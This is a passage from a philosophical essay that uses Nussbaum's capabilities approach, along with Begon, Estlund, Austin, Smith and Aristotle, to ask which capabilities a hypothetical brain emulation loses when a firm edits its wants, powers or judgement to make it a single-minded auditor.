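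The wants edit is harder to classify. According to Tengland, Nussbaum counts personality traits, skills, knowledge and health among a person's internal capabilities, and being musical or fond of company might pass for a personality trait. Tengland's own list of the internal parts of a capability is more explicit, with basic abilities such as walking and reasoning, dispositions such as being able to feel emotions, competences such as riding a bicycle, and "general psychological motivation". He includes motivation, such as wanting to get up in the morning and go about things, because people can't use their other abilities without it. He also holds that a person lacks a capability if she has too little of any one necessary part. Someone with healthy legs, free time, a safe park nearby and no motivation to do anything would therefore lack the capability to walk in the park.

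Tengland's argument supports counting motivation, but it doesn't cover the auditor, who has plenty of general motivation, all of it directed at accounts. Tengland also says that personality and temperament contribute to a capability without being strictly necessary for it, so on his view a person could lack a musical temperament and still have the capability for music.

Not wanting something can't be enough to remove the capability for it. If every capability required the matching want, someone who is fasting would lack the capability to eat, because she doesn't want to eat now. A person's capability set would then contain little except what she was going to do anyway, and the approach would lose the difference between fasting and starving.

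Perhaps someone who cannot come to want a thing lacks the capability for it. That would distinguish the auditor from the person who is fasting, who can change her mind. But most people could never come to want to eat rotting meat, and it would be odd to say that their revulsion makes them physically unable to swallow it. If the inability to want something matters for capability, it probably matters more for some functionings than for others.

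### The monk and the asexual person

Begon (2017), in *Capabilities for All?*, provides an argument that works in this selective way. Jessica Begon compares a celibate monk with an asexual person, meaning someone who feels no sexual desire. Nussbaum's list includes opportunities for sexual satisfaction, as a part of bodily integrity, and neither of these people uses them. Begon thinks that the monk nevertheless has the capability and that the asexual person does not. Her argument can be set out in five steps:

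1. A capability is a substantive opportunity to achieve a particular functioning, and freedom from interference is not enough to provide one.
2. Nobody has a substantive opportunity to achieve something of which she is incapable.
3. Sexual satisfaction requires more than performing an act. The person must also do it because she desires that satisfaction, since this is what makes the functioning valuable.
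4. Asexual people don't have this desire, and at least some of them can't have the satisfaction.
5. Therefore, as long as they are asexual, they lack the capability for sexual satisfaction, whatever law and custom allow.

The monk is in a different position. No law or stigma stops him, he understands what he is giving up, and he could have it. Declining matters to him because he does it for a spiritual life he values more. An observer who recorded only what the two people did might see no difference between them, as with fasting and starving.

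The argument depends mostly on the third step. A critic could say that the functioning is having sex, which asexual people are typically able to do. Begon accepts that they are able to, and that some choose to for a partner's sake, but she replies that they then achieve a different functioning, such as meeting someone else's emotional needs. This seems right, because an evaluator who recorded "sexual satisfaction" for someone who had sex without any desire would have missed why it is on a list of valuable functionings.

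Begon concludes that Nussbaum's list is wrong to treat the capability for sexual satisfaction as necessary to a dignified life. She does not conclude that asexual people are deprived, since many of them consider their lives fully flourishing. Nussbaum hopes that people with very different values can agree on the list for political purposes. Begon thinks this can work for people who merely dislike an item. Hobbes, for example, thought laughter an expression of vainglory, but he could have accepted that it matters in other people's lives. An asexual person, however, would have to agree that no life is dignified without a capability she lacks. Nussbaum must therefore remove the item or leave asexual people out of the agreement, and Begon finds both unacceptable.

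Begon's parallel case is autism. Nussbaum's capability for affiliation includes showing concern for other people, engaging in social interaction and imagining another person's situation. Begon writes that some autistic people seem unable to do at least some of these things, and that many of them don't think they are worse off. They want other people to understand them rather than cure them.

Someone can find social interaction difficult and still be capable of it, and autistic people differ greatly from one another, as Begon points out. Many have close friendships. Some of the difficulty also comes from other people, who may refuse to communicate in any way but their own. The autism example is also a weaker parallel to the wants edit, because trouble reading a conversation is a matter of skill and circumstances, and someone who has it may want company very much. The example gives good reason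 to doubt Nussbaum's description of affiliation, but little reason to think that a missing want removes a capability. The asexuality case does give such a reason, though it resembles the auditor's case only in its logic. Nobody made asexual people as they are to profit from them, and they have as many other interests and attachments as anyone else.

### Play and friendship

Begon doesn't discuss emulations, so applying her argument to the auditor is an inference. Her argument applies wherever wanting something for its own sake is part of what makes the functioning valuable. A rough test is whether someone who did the same thing for an ulterior reason would fail to achieve the functioning.

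Play fails this test. When the auditor plays the sarabande to get the ledgers, she makes music, but she is working. In Tengland's summary of Nussbaum's list, the capability is to play, laugh and enjoy recreational activities, and the auditor enjoys only the client's ledgers that afternoon.

An auditor edited to want only her task can still do what friends do, but she can no longer be a friend, because a friend cares about the other person for that person's own sake. Suppose her firm discovers that evening calls to her sister make her more accurate, and tells her so. She rings every evening, asks sensible questions and remembers the date of her sister's hospital appointment, all to avoid mistakes in the accounts. If her sister found out, she would probably feel that she had lost someone, although the calls were as long and as attentive as before.

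Voting is different, because a vote counts the same whatever the voter's motive. Someone who votes only to please her father has still voted. If a referendum threatened to abolish company audits, the edited auditor would vote. Motive is also irrelevant to whether someone moves about, is nourished or has shelter. Begon uses voting to make the same contrast. Capability theorists think it unjust to deny the vote to people who have no interest in using it, and they can say so consistently because those people could vote. Only some kinds of learning depend on motive. The auditor can master a new accounting standard, but she can't study the history of the cello out of curiosity.

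By this argument, the wants edit removes the capabilities for play and friendship, even though it leaves all the auditor's skills intact. In Sen's model, she kept all eight of her possible days after a wants edit. But six of those days include play, company or both, and she can now only go through the motions of playing or keeping company. That leaves the day of the task alone and the empty day, the same two that the powers edit left her.

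A motive belongs in the description of a functioning only if the functioning loses most of its value without it. This restriction answers the objection that whether the worker has a capability depends entirely on how the functioning is described. She has the capability for "playing the cello" but not for "playing the cello for pleasure", and if any motive could be added, one could take capabilities away from anybody. A person without patriotic feelings would lack the capability for "voting out of patriotism". But a vote gives the voter a share of political power whether or not she feels patriotic, while a game that nobody enjoys has lost most of what makes games worth playing. Whether a motive belongs in the description has to be argued for each functioning separately, and some cases will be hard to decide. A meal eaten without appetite, for example, is as nourishing as any other but worse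 as a social occasion.

The argument covers fewer ordinary people than it might seem to. Begon discusses Rutger Claassen and Marcus Düwell's Humourless Warrior, an invented character with no capacity for humour. By the reasoning above, he also lacks the capability for laughter. That describes him fairly, and it doesn't imply that anyone has wronged him or that he needs treatment. People who dislike particular games are not in his position, since they can nearly always find something else they would enjoy. The edited auditor can't find anything she would enjoy outside her work.

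### Being unable to bring oneself to

Some philosophers think that all such cases rest on a confusion. Kadri Vihvelin holds that the woman in Wolf's example is able to scream, because she knows how to and "doesn't have laryngitis", but is unable to *bring herself to* scream. Vihvelin thinks people fail to distinguish these two abilities and so mistake a fact about the will for a fact about ability. A defender of the firm could likewise say that the auditor is able to play but unable to bring herself to.

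Southwood and Gilabert argue that the distinction can't save the conditional analysis, whichever of two things "bringing oneself to do something" means. It might mean making a deliberate choice, reached by reasoning. People often act without doing that, so a woman too frightened to deliberate might still be able to scream spontaneously. But then ability can't depend on what someone would do after deliberating. If a friend throws a cricket ball at you as you come through the door, you may well be able to catch it, although you would certainly miss if you stopped to deliberate. Alternatively, it might mean making only the kind of choice that every intentional action requires. A person who can't make that choice has no way of performing the action, and it is hard to see in what sense she is able to.

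For the auditor, the question is whether she still has any way to achieve each functioning. She could still play the cello if doing so helped her with the ledgers. But friendship requires caring about someone for their own sake, and no reason to do with accounts can make her care about her sister in that way, so she cannot achieve it.

David Estlund defends the distinction between willing and doing for a different purpose, which is to ask whether the limits of human nature also limit what justice can demand. Wiens (2015) explains Estlund's view and argues against it in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*. Estlund defines people as able to do something exactly when they would usually succeed if they tried and didn't give up. His example is Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the road and pleads that he is too selfish to do anything else. Bill would succeed in disposing of it properly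 if he tried and didn't give up, so he is able to, and his selfishness is no excuse. Estlund concludes that "can't will" doesn't imply "can't do", but he makes an exception for phobias, addictions and compulsions.

Wiens accepts the definition for the sake of argument and concludes that trying and not giving up must mean making repeated attempts in good faith. If it meant completing every step, a person who can't do a backflip would wrongly count as able to perform a dive that includes one, because she would succeed if she completed all the parts. If it meant only starting, Bill would wrongly count as unable to reach the communal bin if he set off every week, lost interest halfway and dumped the rubbish by the road.

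On that reading, a lack of motivation can remove an ability. Wiens imagines Claudia, who writes impeccable prose and sincerely tries several times over many years to write a book, but is defeated each time by despair and lack of confidence. Because she tends to fail despite honest effort, she is unable to write a book by Estlund's own definition. Danny, who gives up after a week because he can't be bothered, may well be able to. Wiens judges ability by how often a person would succeed across the possible worlds in which she kept trying, and he would still call Claudia unable if she finished a book in only 5 per cent of them. By the same reasoning, the auditor would be unable to become fond of her sister again even if an imperfect edit left her a very small chance of doing so.

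The auditor differs from both Bill and Claudia because she has no reason to try and isn't resisting one. But on Estlund's definition, ability depends on what would happen *if* she tried, and she would try if the task required it. Suppose a colleague persuades her that people with hobbies and friends make better auditors. For a year she does her best to enjoy the cello and to become fond of her sister. Her playing is as good as ever and her visits are punctual. But she gets no pleasure from the music, and her sister's illness worries her only because it might affect her accuracy. She fails however hard she tries, because the engineers have made sure such wants never form.

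By Wiens's version of the definition, she is therefore able to make music, visit her sister and vote, but unable to play or to have a friend. Begon's argument drew the line in the same place. This agreement gives the line some support, because the two arguments start from different questions and Estlund framed his definition to keep lack of motivation from counting as inability. Estlund might reply that his view was never meant to apply to a clinical case like this one, but that would concede the point about the auditor.

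There is a further reason to be wary of applying Estlund's conclusion to capabilities. His view is attractive partly because people like Bill would otherwise escape their duties by being selfish enough. In the auditor's case, saying "she could if she wanted to" benefits the firm that stopped her from wanting to. Choosing a stricter sense of "able" for that reason alone, however, would be open to a criticism Wiens makes of another philosopher, Holly Lawford-Smith. Wiens objects that she chooses a definition of ability because it keeps people from escaping moral responsibility, which assumes what she needs to prove. A better argument for the stricter sense is that play and friendship partly consist of wanting something for its own sake.

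### Control over areas of life

The firm still has a good reply. If asexual people can lack a capability on Nussbaum's list and live fully dignified lives, perhaps the auditor can lack a few more and do the same. Begon's five-step argument doesn't answer this, since she designed it to show that lacking the capability need not make a life worse. But her proposal for improving the list suggests an answer.

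Begon would define capabilities as opportunities to control central areas of life, rather than as opportunities to perform particular functionings. For example, she would replace opportunities for sexual satisfaction with control over matters of sexual expression. A religious conservative, a believer in free love, a celibate and an asexual person could all agree that this control is important, though they would use it very differently. Under this definition, a deaf person would be entitled to the offer of an implant that lets her hear, and also to education in a suitable medium, translators and visible traffic signals, so that she could live well without hearing. Begon limits such claims to areas that matter to a dignified life, so control over one's health doesn't entitle anyone to take the equivalent in cash and spend it on a Stradivarius.

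The powers edit clearly reduces the auditor's control, because it leaves her only one option in music and in company, which is to do nothing. Begon considers the worry that disabled people also have too few options for real control, and answers that few impairments leave a person with only one option in an area of life. She adds in a note that it is impermissible to limit someone's choices artificially until only one option remains. That is a good description of what the engineers have done, though Begon wasn't thinking of brain emulations.

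Whether the auditor still has control after the wants edit depends on what control includes. If it means only that her decisions about music take effect, she has as much control as the monk, because she decides not to play and nobody overrules her. But Begon usually describes control as the freedom to *form* and pursue one's own conception of the good. The auditor can still pursue aims in every area of life, but outside her work she can no longer form any, except as a means to the task. An asexual person can still form aims about relationships. Begon notes that some asexual people have sexual relationships, some have romantic relationships without sex and others have neither, and they decide this according to their own values. The engineers settled the auditor's decisions about company when they edited her wants.

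Understanding control this way answers the firm, because the asexual person has the capability that matters and the auditor does not. Control also covers more of the auditor's life than the argument from desire did. She keeps the capability to vote, if that means being able to cast a ballot, but she has no control over the political part of her life, because she will always vote as the accounts require. The devoted colleague has that control, because she could vote for a party that would put auditors out of work if she thought its policies fair.

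Begon might not accept this extension. She allows people to use their control to choose a life in which they rarely need it, and she doesn't assume that they should keep their autonomy forever. But people who choose such a life give up control by exercising it, and so far nobody has asked the auditor to make that choice.

After the judgement edit, the auditor can still achieve every functioning. She still enjoys the cello and loves her sister, so by the argument from desire she has lost nothing. But she can only pursue her aims, not revise them, so she has lost part of her control. Nussbaum lists the ability to revise aims separately as practical reason, which people use to decide what to do with their other capabilities.

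The conditional sense of "able" is the least convincing one for play and friendship. In this sense, the auditor is able to do something if she would do it given the want, but the want is what the engineers removed. The conditional sense works much better for voting and moving about, where the missing want is not part of the functioning. The table gives the verdicts after an edit to her wants that leaves her hours and skills intact. The last column uses the fuller sense of control, which includes forming aims that don't serve the task.

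| Functioning | Would do it if she wanted to | Would succeed if, wanting only the task, she sincerely tried | Can bring herself to do it | Controls that area of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving about | Yes | Yes | When it serves the task | No |
| Voting | Yes | Yes | When it serves the task | No |
| Making music | Yes | Yes | When it serves the task | No |
| Play | Yes | No | No | No |
| Friendship | Yes | No | No | No |

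## Practical reason: being able to question one's own aims

Practical reason is the sixth of Nussbaum's ten central capabilities. *Turning Capabilities into Functionings* (Austin, 2017) quotes her definition, in which a person with practical reason can form a conception of the good and reflect critically on how she plans her life. She also needs certain outside conditions, including at least some protection for freedom of conscience and religious observance. The firm could give the edited auditor these protections in full at no cost. Whether she has the capability would then depend on whether the engineers left her able to form a conception of the good and question her own plans.

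Nussbaum thinks that practical reason and affiliation organise the other eight capabilities. People use practical reason to choose among the rest, but it also affects the way they have them. In Nussbaum's example, people who keep an adult well nourished but give her no say in what she eats are caring for her as they would for an infant, and Nussbaum doesn't think that is enough for a life with dignity. Affiliation has a similar role because people make most of their plans with others or for their sake.

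Extra happiness can't make up for losing a capability like this. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, holds that the central capabilities differ in quality, so putting them on a single numerical scale distorts them. If she is right, the firm can't reply that the auditor gained more in contentment than she lost in practical reason.

### Working out how and deciding whether

The edited auditor reasons very well. When a client hides a loss by passing it between six subsidiaries, she finds it within a morning, and she invents a test for duplicate invoices that her unedited colleagues copy. Anyone who says she lacks practical reason must therefore mean another kind of reasoning.

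Nussbaum traces the approach to thinkers including Aristotle and Adam Smith, according to *Martha Nussbaum’s Creating Capabilities* (2011), a Crooked Timber review of her book. Each described a worker who resembles the auditor in some respect, and Aristotle also drew the distinction needed to understand her case. Heath (2008), in *Aristotle on natural slavery*, explains it as the difference between craft and practical wisdom. A potter uses craft to work out what to do if she wants to make a pot, but she needs practical wisdom to judge whether the pot is worth making. Aristotle calls practical wisdom "architectonic" because it guides a whole life.

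Practical reasoning in this sense takes more than weighing one thing against another, as an engineer does with a bridge's strength and weight, or the auditor with thoroughness and speed. In Heath's example, someone meets a hungry person and wants to help. The food to hand belongs to somebody else, so he looks for another way to help, perhaps by asking the owner. Considerations from anywhere in his life can count against what he was about to do, whereas after a wants edit only considerations about the accounts can count against anything the auditor does.

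People mostly question an aim by weighing it against their other aims. A cellist asks whether six hours of practice a day are worth it because she also wants to see her children. Someone who has only one aim can ask whether she is pursuing it well, but she has no other aim to weigh it against.

### What each edit does to practical reason

The judgement edit removes practical reason almost by definition. The auditor keeps her old aims and the reasons she once had for them, but she can't work out new ones. If her sister died, she would grieve but go on wanting to ring her every evening, unable to reconsider how to spend that time.

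After a powers edit, whether the auditor keeps her practical reason depends on how thorough the engineers were. If they took only the cello and the conversation, she could still ask whether her life was worth living and decide that it was not, though she would have very little else to use her practical reason on. But checking accounts doesn't require the ability to ask whether to check them, so engineers who removed everything the task didn't need would remove that ability too. A complete powers edit therefore includes a judgement edit. Even an incomplete one might weaken her judgement over time. Austin argues that practical reasoning is social, because relationships sustain a person's sense of who she is and shape her goals, and the auditor can no longer follow a conversation about anything except accounts.

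The wants edit is the difficult case because it leaves reasoning intact. The auditor can still make a strong case against spending one's whole life on accounts. Whether that case could change her depends on an old dispute. Hume thought that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can only find ways of satisfying wants a person already has. If Hume is right, every argument that moves the auditor has to start from her want to check accounts, and none will lead her to want friendship for its own sake. Philosophers in Kant's tradition think that recognising a good reason can produce a new want. If they are right, she might read about friendship, conclude that it was worth having and begin to want it despite the edit.

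A firm that wanted the edit to be permanent would stop the worker's conclusions from turning into wants. She could then question her aims but never revise them. She would be like a company board that may discuss anything but pass no resolutions. Its members might see clearly that the company is heading for ruin, but nobody would say that they ran it. So the permanent wants edit seems to take away practical reason. This conclusion is less secure than the one about the judgement edit, and anyone who thinks critical reflection consists only of understanding arguments will reject it.

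### Austin's activation factor

Austin thinks capability theorists have never said exactly where practical reason belongs in the approach, and finds Nussbaum's description of it as "organizing and suffusing" the other capabilities somewhat vague. Austin proposes adding a stage to Sen's model. Commodities and conversion factors still determine a set of possible functionings, which Austin calls a person's *objective* capabilities. Practical reason then filters this set, leaving only the options she can see as consistent with her values and her sense of who she is. These are her *effective* capabilities, and she chooses one of them and acts on it. Austin calls practical reason an "activation factor" because no possible functioning becomes actual until she chooses it.

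In one example, two school-leavers, Deborah and Christine, have the same talent and exam results. Deborah's parents went to university, and everyone has always assumed she will go too. Nobody close to Christine has gone, and her family would say the debt isn't worth it and university is not for people like them. Christine takes a job in a call centre. No external obstacle stopped her from applying, so university was among her objective capabilities, but she never saw it as a possibility for herself.

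When applied to the auditor, the model distinguishes cases that Sen's treats alike. Under the earlier assumptions about her day, she has eight objectively possible days before any edit. A wants edit leaves all eight possible, but only the day of the task alone still makes sense to her, so her effective set shrinks to one. A powers edit leaves two objectively possible days, and her effective set again contains only the day of the task alone. For her devoted colleague, who has thought about the cello and decided against it, all eight days remain both objectively possible and in the effective set.

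The wants edit fixes the activation factor in a single position rather than switching it off. Someone with severe apathy has options and acts on none of them, whereas the auditor acts on one every morning without hesitation. The judgement edit takes away her ability to filter her options by different values next year. Austin's notation can't show this because the formal model describes a person at one time. On the day after the edit, her values let through exactly the options they let through before, so both sets are unchanged.

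Tania Burchardt reports an objection to counting mental states in this way. Given everything that influences a person, she may have been able to choose only what she did choose, which would reduce every capability set to a single option. Austin replies that the proposal picks out one kind of mental process, practical reasoning, and that effective capabilities, unlike functionings, are still hypothetical. This reply doesn't solve the problem for the auditor, whose effective set contains only the day she lives. That may not be a fault in the measure, since the engineers intended this result.

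The devoted colleague is more of a problem for Austin. In the formal model, a person's practical reasoning determines how likely she is to choose each option, and Christine was very unlikely to choose university. The colleague is also very unlikely to play the cello tomorrow. If a low probability were enough to remove the cello from her options, she would be no freer than the auditor. But Austin also imagines Deborah, who thinks carefully about university, decides that she values her family and friends above all else, and takes a job in the same call centre. Austin counts her as better off than Christine because she chose from a wider set of options. So an option must drop out because the person can't take it seriously, not merely because she is unlikely to choose it.

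Austin finds support in a passage where Sen says that social conditioning may leave a woman without the courage to choose something, or even to desire it. Sen thinks it would be unfair to assess her as if she had that choice. But the passage, like Sen's bicycle example, concerns something the person would value if she had it. It therefore covers the auditor whose wants have been edited only if what the auditor would have valued before the edit counts.

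### What would show that she can still reconsider

An observer couldn't tell whether the auditor can question her own aims by watching her work, because her colleague works in the same way. Her arguments wouldn't show it either, since any edit that leaves her intelligence intact also leaves her able to repeat an argument she can't act on.

Giving her new facts and seeing what they change would be more useful. Some facts bear only on method. If she learns of faster software, she will adopt it, which shows that she can still work out how to do her task. Others bear on whether to do the task at all. One could tell her that the clients shred her reports unread, that one of them relies on her signature to hide thefts from its pension fund, or that her sister is dying. A person who can reconsider might hear all three and carry on, so a single refusal to stop shows little. The pattern over many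 cases is better evidence. Someone who can reconsider will usually respond more to a strong reason than to a weak one, and something will make her stop.

The auditor's single aim makes such tests easy to misread. If a friend persuades her to take Sundays off by showing that rested auditors make fewer mistakes, she has changed her method but not her aim. If the firm promised its largest accounts to workers who showed an open mind, she would fake doubts about her career to get them. A fair test must require her to give up the task if she changes her mind, for example by offering her a real transfer to a post with no accounts.

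With an emulation, an experimenter could also run copies from the same starting point and present each with a different argument, which nobody can do with a human being. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of persuading her, the chance of 59 independent attempts all failing would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5 per cent. Fifty-nine failures would therefore be fair evidence that the chance per attempt was below 5 per cent. They would not be evidence about untried arguments, and each copy would presumably be someone whose life matters as much as the auditor's. The engineers' own records of the edit might be better evidence, and using them would avoid running the copies.

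The firm is a poor judge of the results. Heath cites an experiment in which a hierarchy biased how people saw one another's traits, even though they knew that roles were assigned at random. A manager who sees the auditor only as a subordinate may judge her incapable of running her life, whatever the engineers did.

### People who never ask

Many contented people never question their aims. A farmer might take over his parents' land at twenty, like the life ever after and be puzzled if anyone asked whether farming deserved all his years. Few people would say that he lacks a capability. But if the auditor lacks one because she never questions her aims, it seems that he must lack it too, and capability theorists would then be faulting much of humanity for not reflecting on their lives.

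Nussbaum is more exposed to this objection than most. According to Begon, Nussbaum is sometimes willing to promote functionings directly, including practical reason, health, affiliation and dignity. She also thinks that capabilities would be pointless if people never used them. By that standard, the farmer's ability to reflect might not be enough.

But the farmer probably does reflect, though he wouldn't call it that. When his wife fell ill, he sold half the herd to be at home. When his daughter wanted to study chemistry, he stopped planning to leave her the farm. Each time, he changed his plans for the sake of something other than farming. He has never questioned his life as a whole because nothing has given him reason to, but it is easy to imagine what would. The auditor would keep the same aims even if her sister died or someone told her that her work was worthless.

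Ordinary people can also have aims they can't question. A mother may be unable even to consider abandoning her child and still seem to be in excellent health. Her love is fixed, but she cares about many other things and is still free to rethink her job, her marriage, her religion and how she brings up the child. Her situation would be different if all her aims were this fixed, or if she had no others.

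Christine falls between the farmer and the auditor. Her upbringing kept her from considering university, but a teacher who explained how student loans work might change that. Austin stresses that experience and learning can change people's goals and that socialisation doesn't determine them for good. So the difference between not questioning one's aims and being unable to question them is partly a matter of how much it would take to make the person reconsider. A bad year might be enough for the farmer and a good teacher for Christine. Nothing would be enough for the auditor after a judgement edit or a permanent wants edit. Whether aims that someone else installed can be a person's own is a separate question, since she might be able to revise those aims, or unable to revise aims she chose.

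### Smith's labourer

People can also lose the ability to question by not using it. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith argues that a man whom the division of labour confines for life to "a few very simple operations" never has to solve a problem, so he loses the habit of using his understanding and generally becomes as stupid and ignorant as a human being can. He can no longer enjoy a rational conversation, feel anything tender or generous, or judge many of the ordinary duties of private life. Smith thinks he gains skill at his trade at the expense of these other abilities.

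Nussbaum's chapter *Mutilated and Deformed*, on Smith and the material basis of human capabilities, takes its title from Smith's phrase for what people suffer when they can't use their minds properly. She draws on him to argue that people are entitled to education. A society that puts someone to narrow work without schooling damages the person as well as her prospects.

The auditor's work is complex, and she solves new problems all day, but they are all about how to check accounts. Smith's mechanism is that people lose abilities they have no occasion to use, and she never has occasion to ask whether the accounts are worth checking. Even if an imperfect edit to her wants left her able to ask this, years of this work might wear the ability away, particularly if she is an emulation that prunes unused connections. The devoted colleague, who chose her life freely, could lose the ability too, though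 more slowly.

Smith thought schooling could prevent a labourer's work from dulling his talents. Liberal Currents' *Adam Smith's Radical Tools* quotes his view that a philosopher and a street porter differ less by nature than by habit, custom and education. On this view, the labourer started with talents as good as anyone's, which gave Smith reason to think schooling could preserve them. Schooling could not undo an edit to the auditor's judgement, because a pupil has to be able to treat an argument as a reason to change, and the edit removes that ability.

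### Aristotle's natural slave

Aristotle explained a similar deficit in the opposite way. He claimed that some people are slaves by nature, because they can understand reason in others without having it themselves, and that they are better off with a master. On Heath's reading, the natural slave can be extremely clever and can even have ideas about what is noble, but he can't bring his actions together under a conception of a good life as a whole. Heath argues that Aristotle can't have meant a general lack of intelligence, because he believed that most non-Greeks were natural slaves but also that the Egyptians invented mathematics, and he knew that Xerxes' generals had solved the problems of moving an army into Greece. Heath adds that no human being fits Aristotle's description, and that enslaving someone who did would still be unjust.

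The description of the natural slave fits the edited auditor all too well, except that the natural slave can respond to reasons that others give. Heath compares the natural slave to himself doing puzzles about rotated shapes, where he can't find the answer but sees why it is right when somebody shows it to him. Aristotle likewise thought that slaves would respond to a master's reasoned advice about how to live. After a judgement edit, the auditor could not respond to such advice.

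Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle's natural slave could not deliberate or merely did not. Jill Frank reads Aristotle as describing someone who can deliberate but consistently fails to, and so could one day stop being a slave. Borçin (2024), in *Rethinking Natural Slavery in Aristotle*, replies that Aristotle says nature marks such people out from birth, and concludes that he thought the defect permanent. If failing to use the capacity were enough, the contented farmer would be a candidate for slavery, which is a good reason not to treat people who never question their lives as unable to question them.

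Aristotle's theory of natural slavery also shows how a description of a deficit can come to justify the treatment of those who have it. In a 2021 talk, the political theorist Josiah Ober suggested why Aristotle needed natural slaves. Aristotle thought that a good society required a great deal of menial labour, and that a life of such labour under a master corrupts a complete human being. So he imagined workers whose souls were already defective, whom the work could not harm. The firm that edits the auditor could argue, with better evidence, that she has neither the wish nor the ability to direct her own life, so nobody wrongs her by directing it for her. Aristotle was wrong about the facts, but the firm's description of her would be accurate, because its engineers had made her that way.

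Even a real inability to deliberate wouldn't justify what Aristotle inferred from it. Church Life Journal's *Aristotle's Irredeemable Ableism* points out that people who can't deliberate soundly might benefit from deferring to others in some things while keeping some control over their own lives. The inability also doesn't explain why the person in charge should be the one who profits from the work. A guardian acting in the auditor's interest would first ask whether someone could repair her judgement.

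Nussbaum has her own reason to resist the argument. In The Nation's interview *Martha Nussbaum Thinks the So-Called Retreat of Liberalism Is an Academic Fad*, she says that we should treat people with severe cognitive disabilities as full equals. In *Beyond the Social Contract*, she bases dignity on an Aristotelian idea in which reason and our animal nature belong together, whereas Kant contrasted the two. She can therefore say that the auditor lacks practical reason but that the auditor's claims on others are as strong as ever. Begon's worry about publicly ranking some lives below others remains, since the auditor would be told that her life falls short of what dignity requires. But that judgment is meant to establish what others owe her, so a firm that cites it as permission misunderstands its purpose.

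Ober thought that Aristotle's theory could guide the design of intelligent machines, which should have a kind of intelligence that isn't harmed by being ruled permanently. He made an exception for any machine whose intelligence was truly human, because servitude could corrupt it as it corrupts us. An emulation is such a machine by assumption. The firm might answer that the judgement edit gives her the kind of intelligence that servitude doesn't harm, but if she could question her life before the edit, the engineers have themselves done the damage that Ober feared servitude would do.

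## Affiliation, play and the rest of Nussbaum's list

A worker without practical reason might still have the other nine capabilities on Nussbaum's list. She could be healthy, safe and well educated, with friends and a garden, and never ask what her life was for. The edits damage different items on the list, so we have to go through it item by item to find out how much the auditor has left.

### The threshold

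Nussbaum thinks a decent government must bring every citizen up to an "ample" minimum in all ten areas. Justice requires at least this, and she leaves open what else it requires. Each nation sets its own minimum, within limits. It should be high enough to be a challenge but not so high that no country could reach it. For some capabilities, such as voting, having enough means having as much as everyone else, because giving women half as many votes as men would insult them. With housing, a small but decent home may be enough even if the neighbours have a bigger one.

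A surplus in one area can't make up for a shortfall in another. Nussbaum imagines people who are comfortable, well fed and secure in every other way, but whose government violates their religious freedom. They still have a claim against the government, and better food would not settle it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspector scores the auditor out of ten on each capability and the threshold is five. Before the edit she scores six on all ten, for a total of 60. Afterwards she scores nine on six capabilities and three on the other four, for a total of 66. The total has improved, but Nussbaum would count four violations because four capabilities are now below the threshold. Nussbaum would also object to adding the scores, because she rejects any common scale for the capabilities.

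The auditor's happiness counts only toward the fourth item on the list, which includes being able to have pleasurable experiences, as she does all day. Nussbaum makes a similar point about children with severe cognitive disabilities. A school could probably keep many of them satisfied without developing their minds, but the court cases that opened public schools to them relied at crucial points on their dignity.

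The firm might argue that its rivals edit their workers and that it will go bankrupt unless it does too. Nussbaum discusses a similar choice faced by poor Indian parents, who keep their children out of school because the family needs their wages. She thinks every option in such a case wrongs someone, and that the right response is to ask how to prevent the choice from arising. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a free midday meal that more than made up for the lost wages, and almost wiped out illiteracy. If competition pushed firms into editing their workers, the comparable remedy would be a rule against it that bound every firm.

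### The ten capabilities without a biological body

Nussbaum wrote her list for human beings, so every entry in the table below is an inference. The entries in the wants edit column depend on the assumptions that the edit is permanent and that play and friendship partly consist of wanting something for its own sake. Those in the powers edit column depend on the assumption that the engineers removed the auditor's capacity for music and conversation but left her able to question her life.

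| Central capability | What it could mean for an emulation | After a wants edit | After a powers edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life: living a life of normal length | Running for at least as long as a human lives | No change | No change |
| Bodily health: good health, food and shelter | A model without faults, enough computing power, secure hardware | No change | No change, unless the missing abilities count as an injury |
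| Bodily integrity: free movement, safety from assault, sexual satisfaction, reproductive choice | Moving between real or simulated places, safety from theft and unwanted editing, a say over copying | Keeps movement, loses sexual satisfaction | Keeps movement |
| Senses, imagination and thought: an educated mind, works of one's own choice, pleasure | Sight and hearing, education, access to music and books | Keeps the skills, enjoys only the task | Loses most of it outside the task |
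| Emotions: love, grief, longing, gratitude, justified anger | The same as for a human | Loses most of it | Keeps it, with few ways to express it |
| Practical reason: forming and questioning a conception of the good | The same as for a human | Loses it | Keeps it |
| Affiliation: concern for others, social interaction, equal respect | Company of humans, other emulations and perhaps copies | Can interact but not care | Can care but hardly interact |
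| Other species: living with concern for animals, plants and nature | Contact through cameras or a robotic body | Loses the concern | Keeps the concern |
| Play: laughter, games, recreation | Leisure in simulated or real places | Loses it, except perhaps laughter | Loses most of it |
| Control over one's environment: politics, property, work | A vote, property, protection from searches of her memory, decent work | Keeps vote and property, falls short at work | Keeps property, but can't follow a political debate |

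The items about the body need the most reinterpretation. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Hanson (2016) predicts what a society of brain emulations would be like. He assumes that engineers could make only limited changes to a mind, so his workers are less thoroughly edited than the auditor, but they live in similar conditions. They earn little more than the cost of running them, yet they need never suffer hunger, sickness or physical pain. Such a worker doesn't need food, but she still needs energy to go on existing and think clearly. Reproductive health has no obvious counterpart for her.

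Her nearest equivalent to reproductive choice is probably a say over who may copy her. Hanson expects most emulations to fear the theft of their minds, which could lead to torture or slavery. Unwanted editing is a similar danger. Nussbaum thinks rape violates a woman's dignity because it invades her inner life of thought and emotion and changes her relationship to herself. By that reasoning, editing the auditor without her consent would gravely violate her integrity even though nobody touched a body. Either edit would then show that she had already lacked a central capability, security against such interference.

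"Normal length" is also hard to apply to an emulation's life. Hanson thinks an emulation could save a backup of herself at least every five minutes of her own time, so she might lose only those minutes in an accident. But he also expects firms to make most of their workers for a single task. A "spur" is a copy that starts work in the morning and retires or ends by evening. Hanson thinks emulations would regard this as a part of their lives they had chosen not to remember, rather than as death. Nussbaum counts every person separately, but her list doesn't settle whether each copy is a person in her own right. If each copy is, a spur's one-day life falls far below the threshold.

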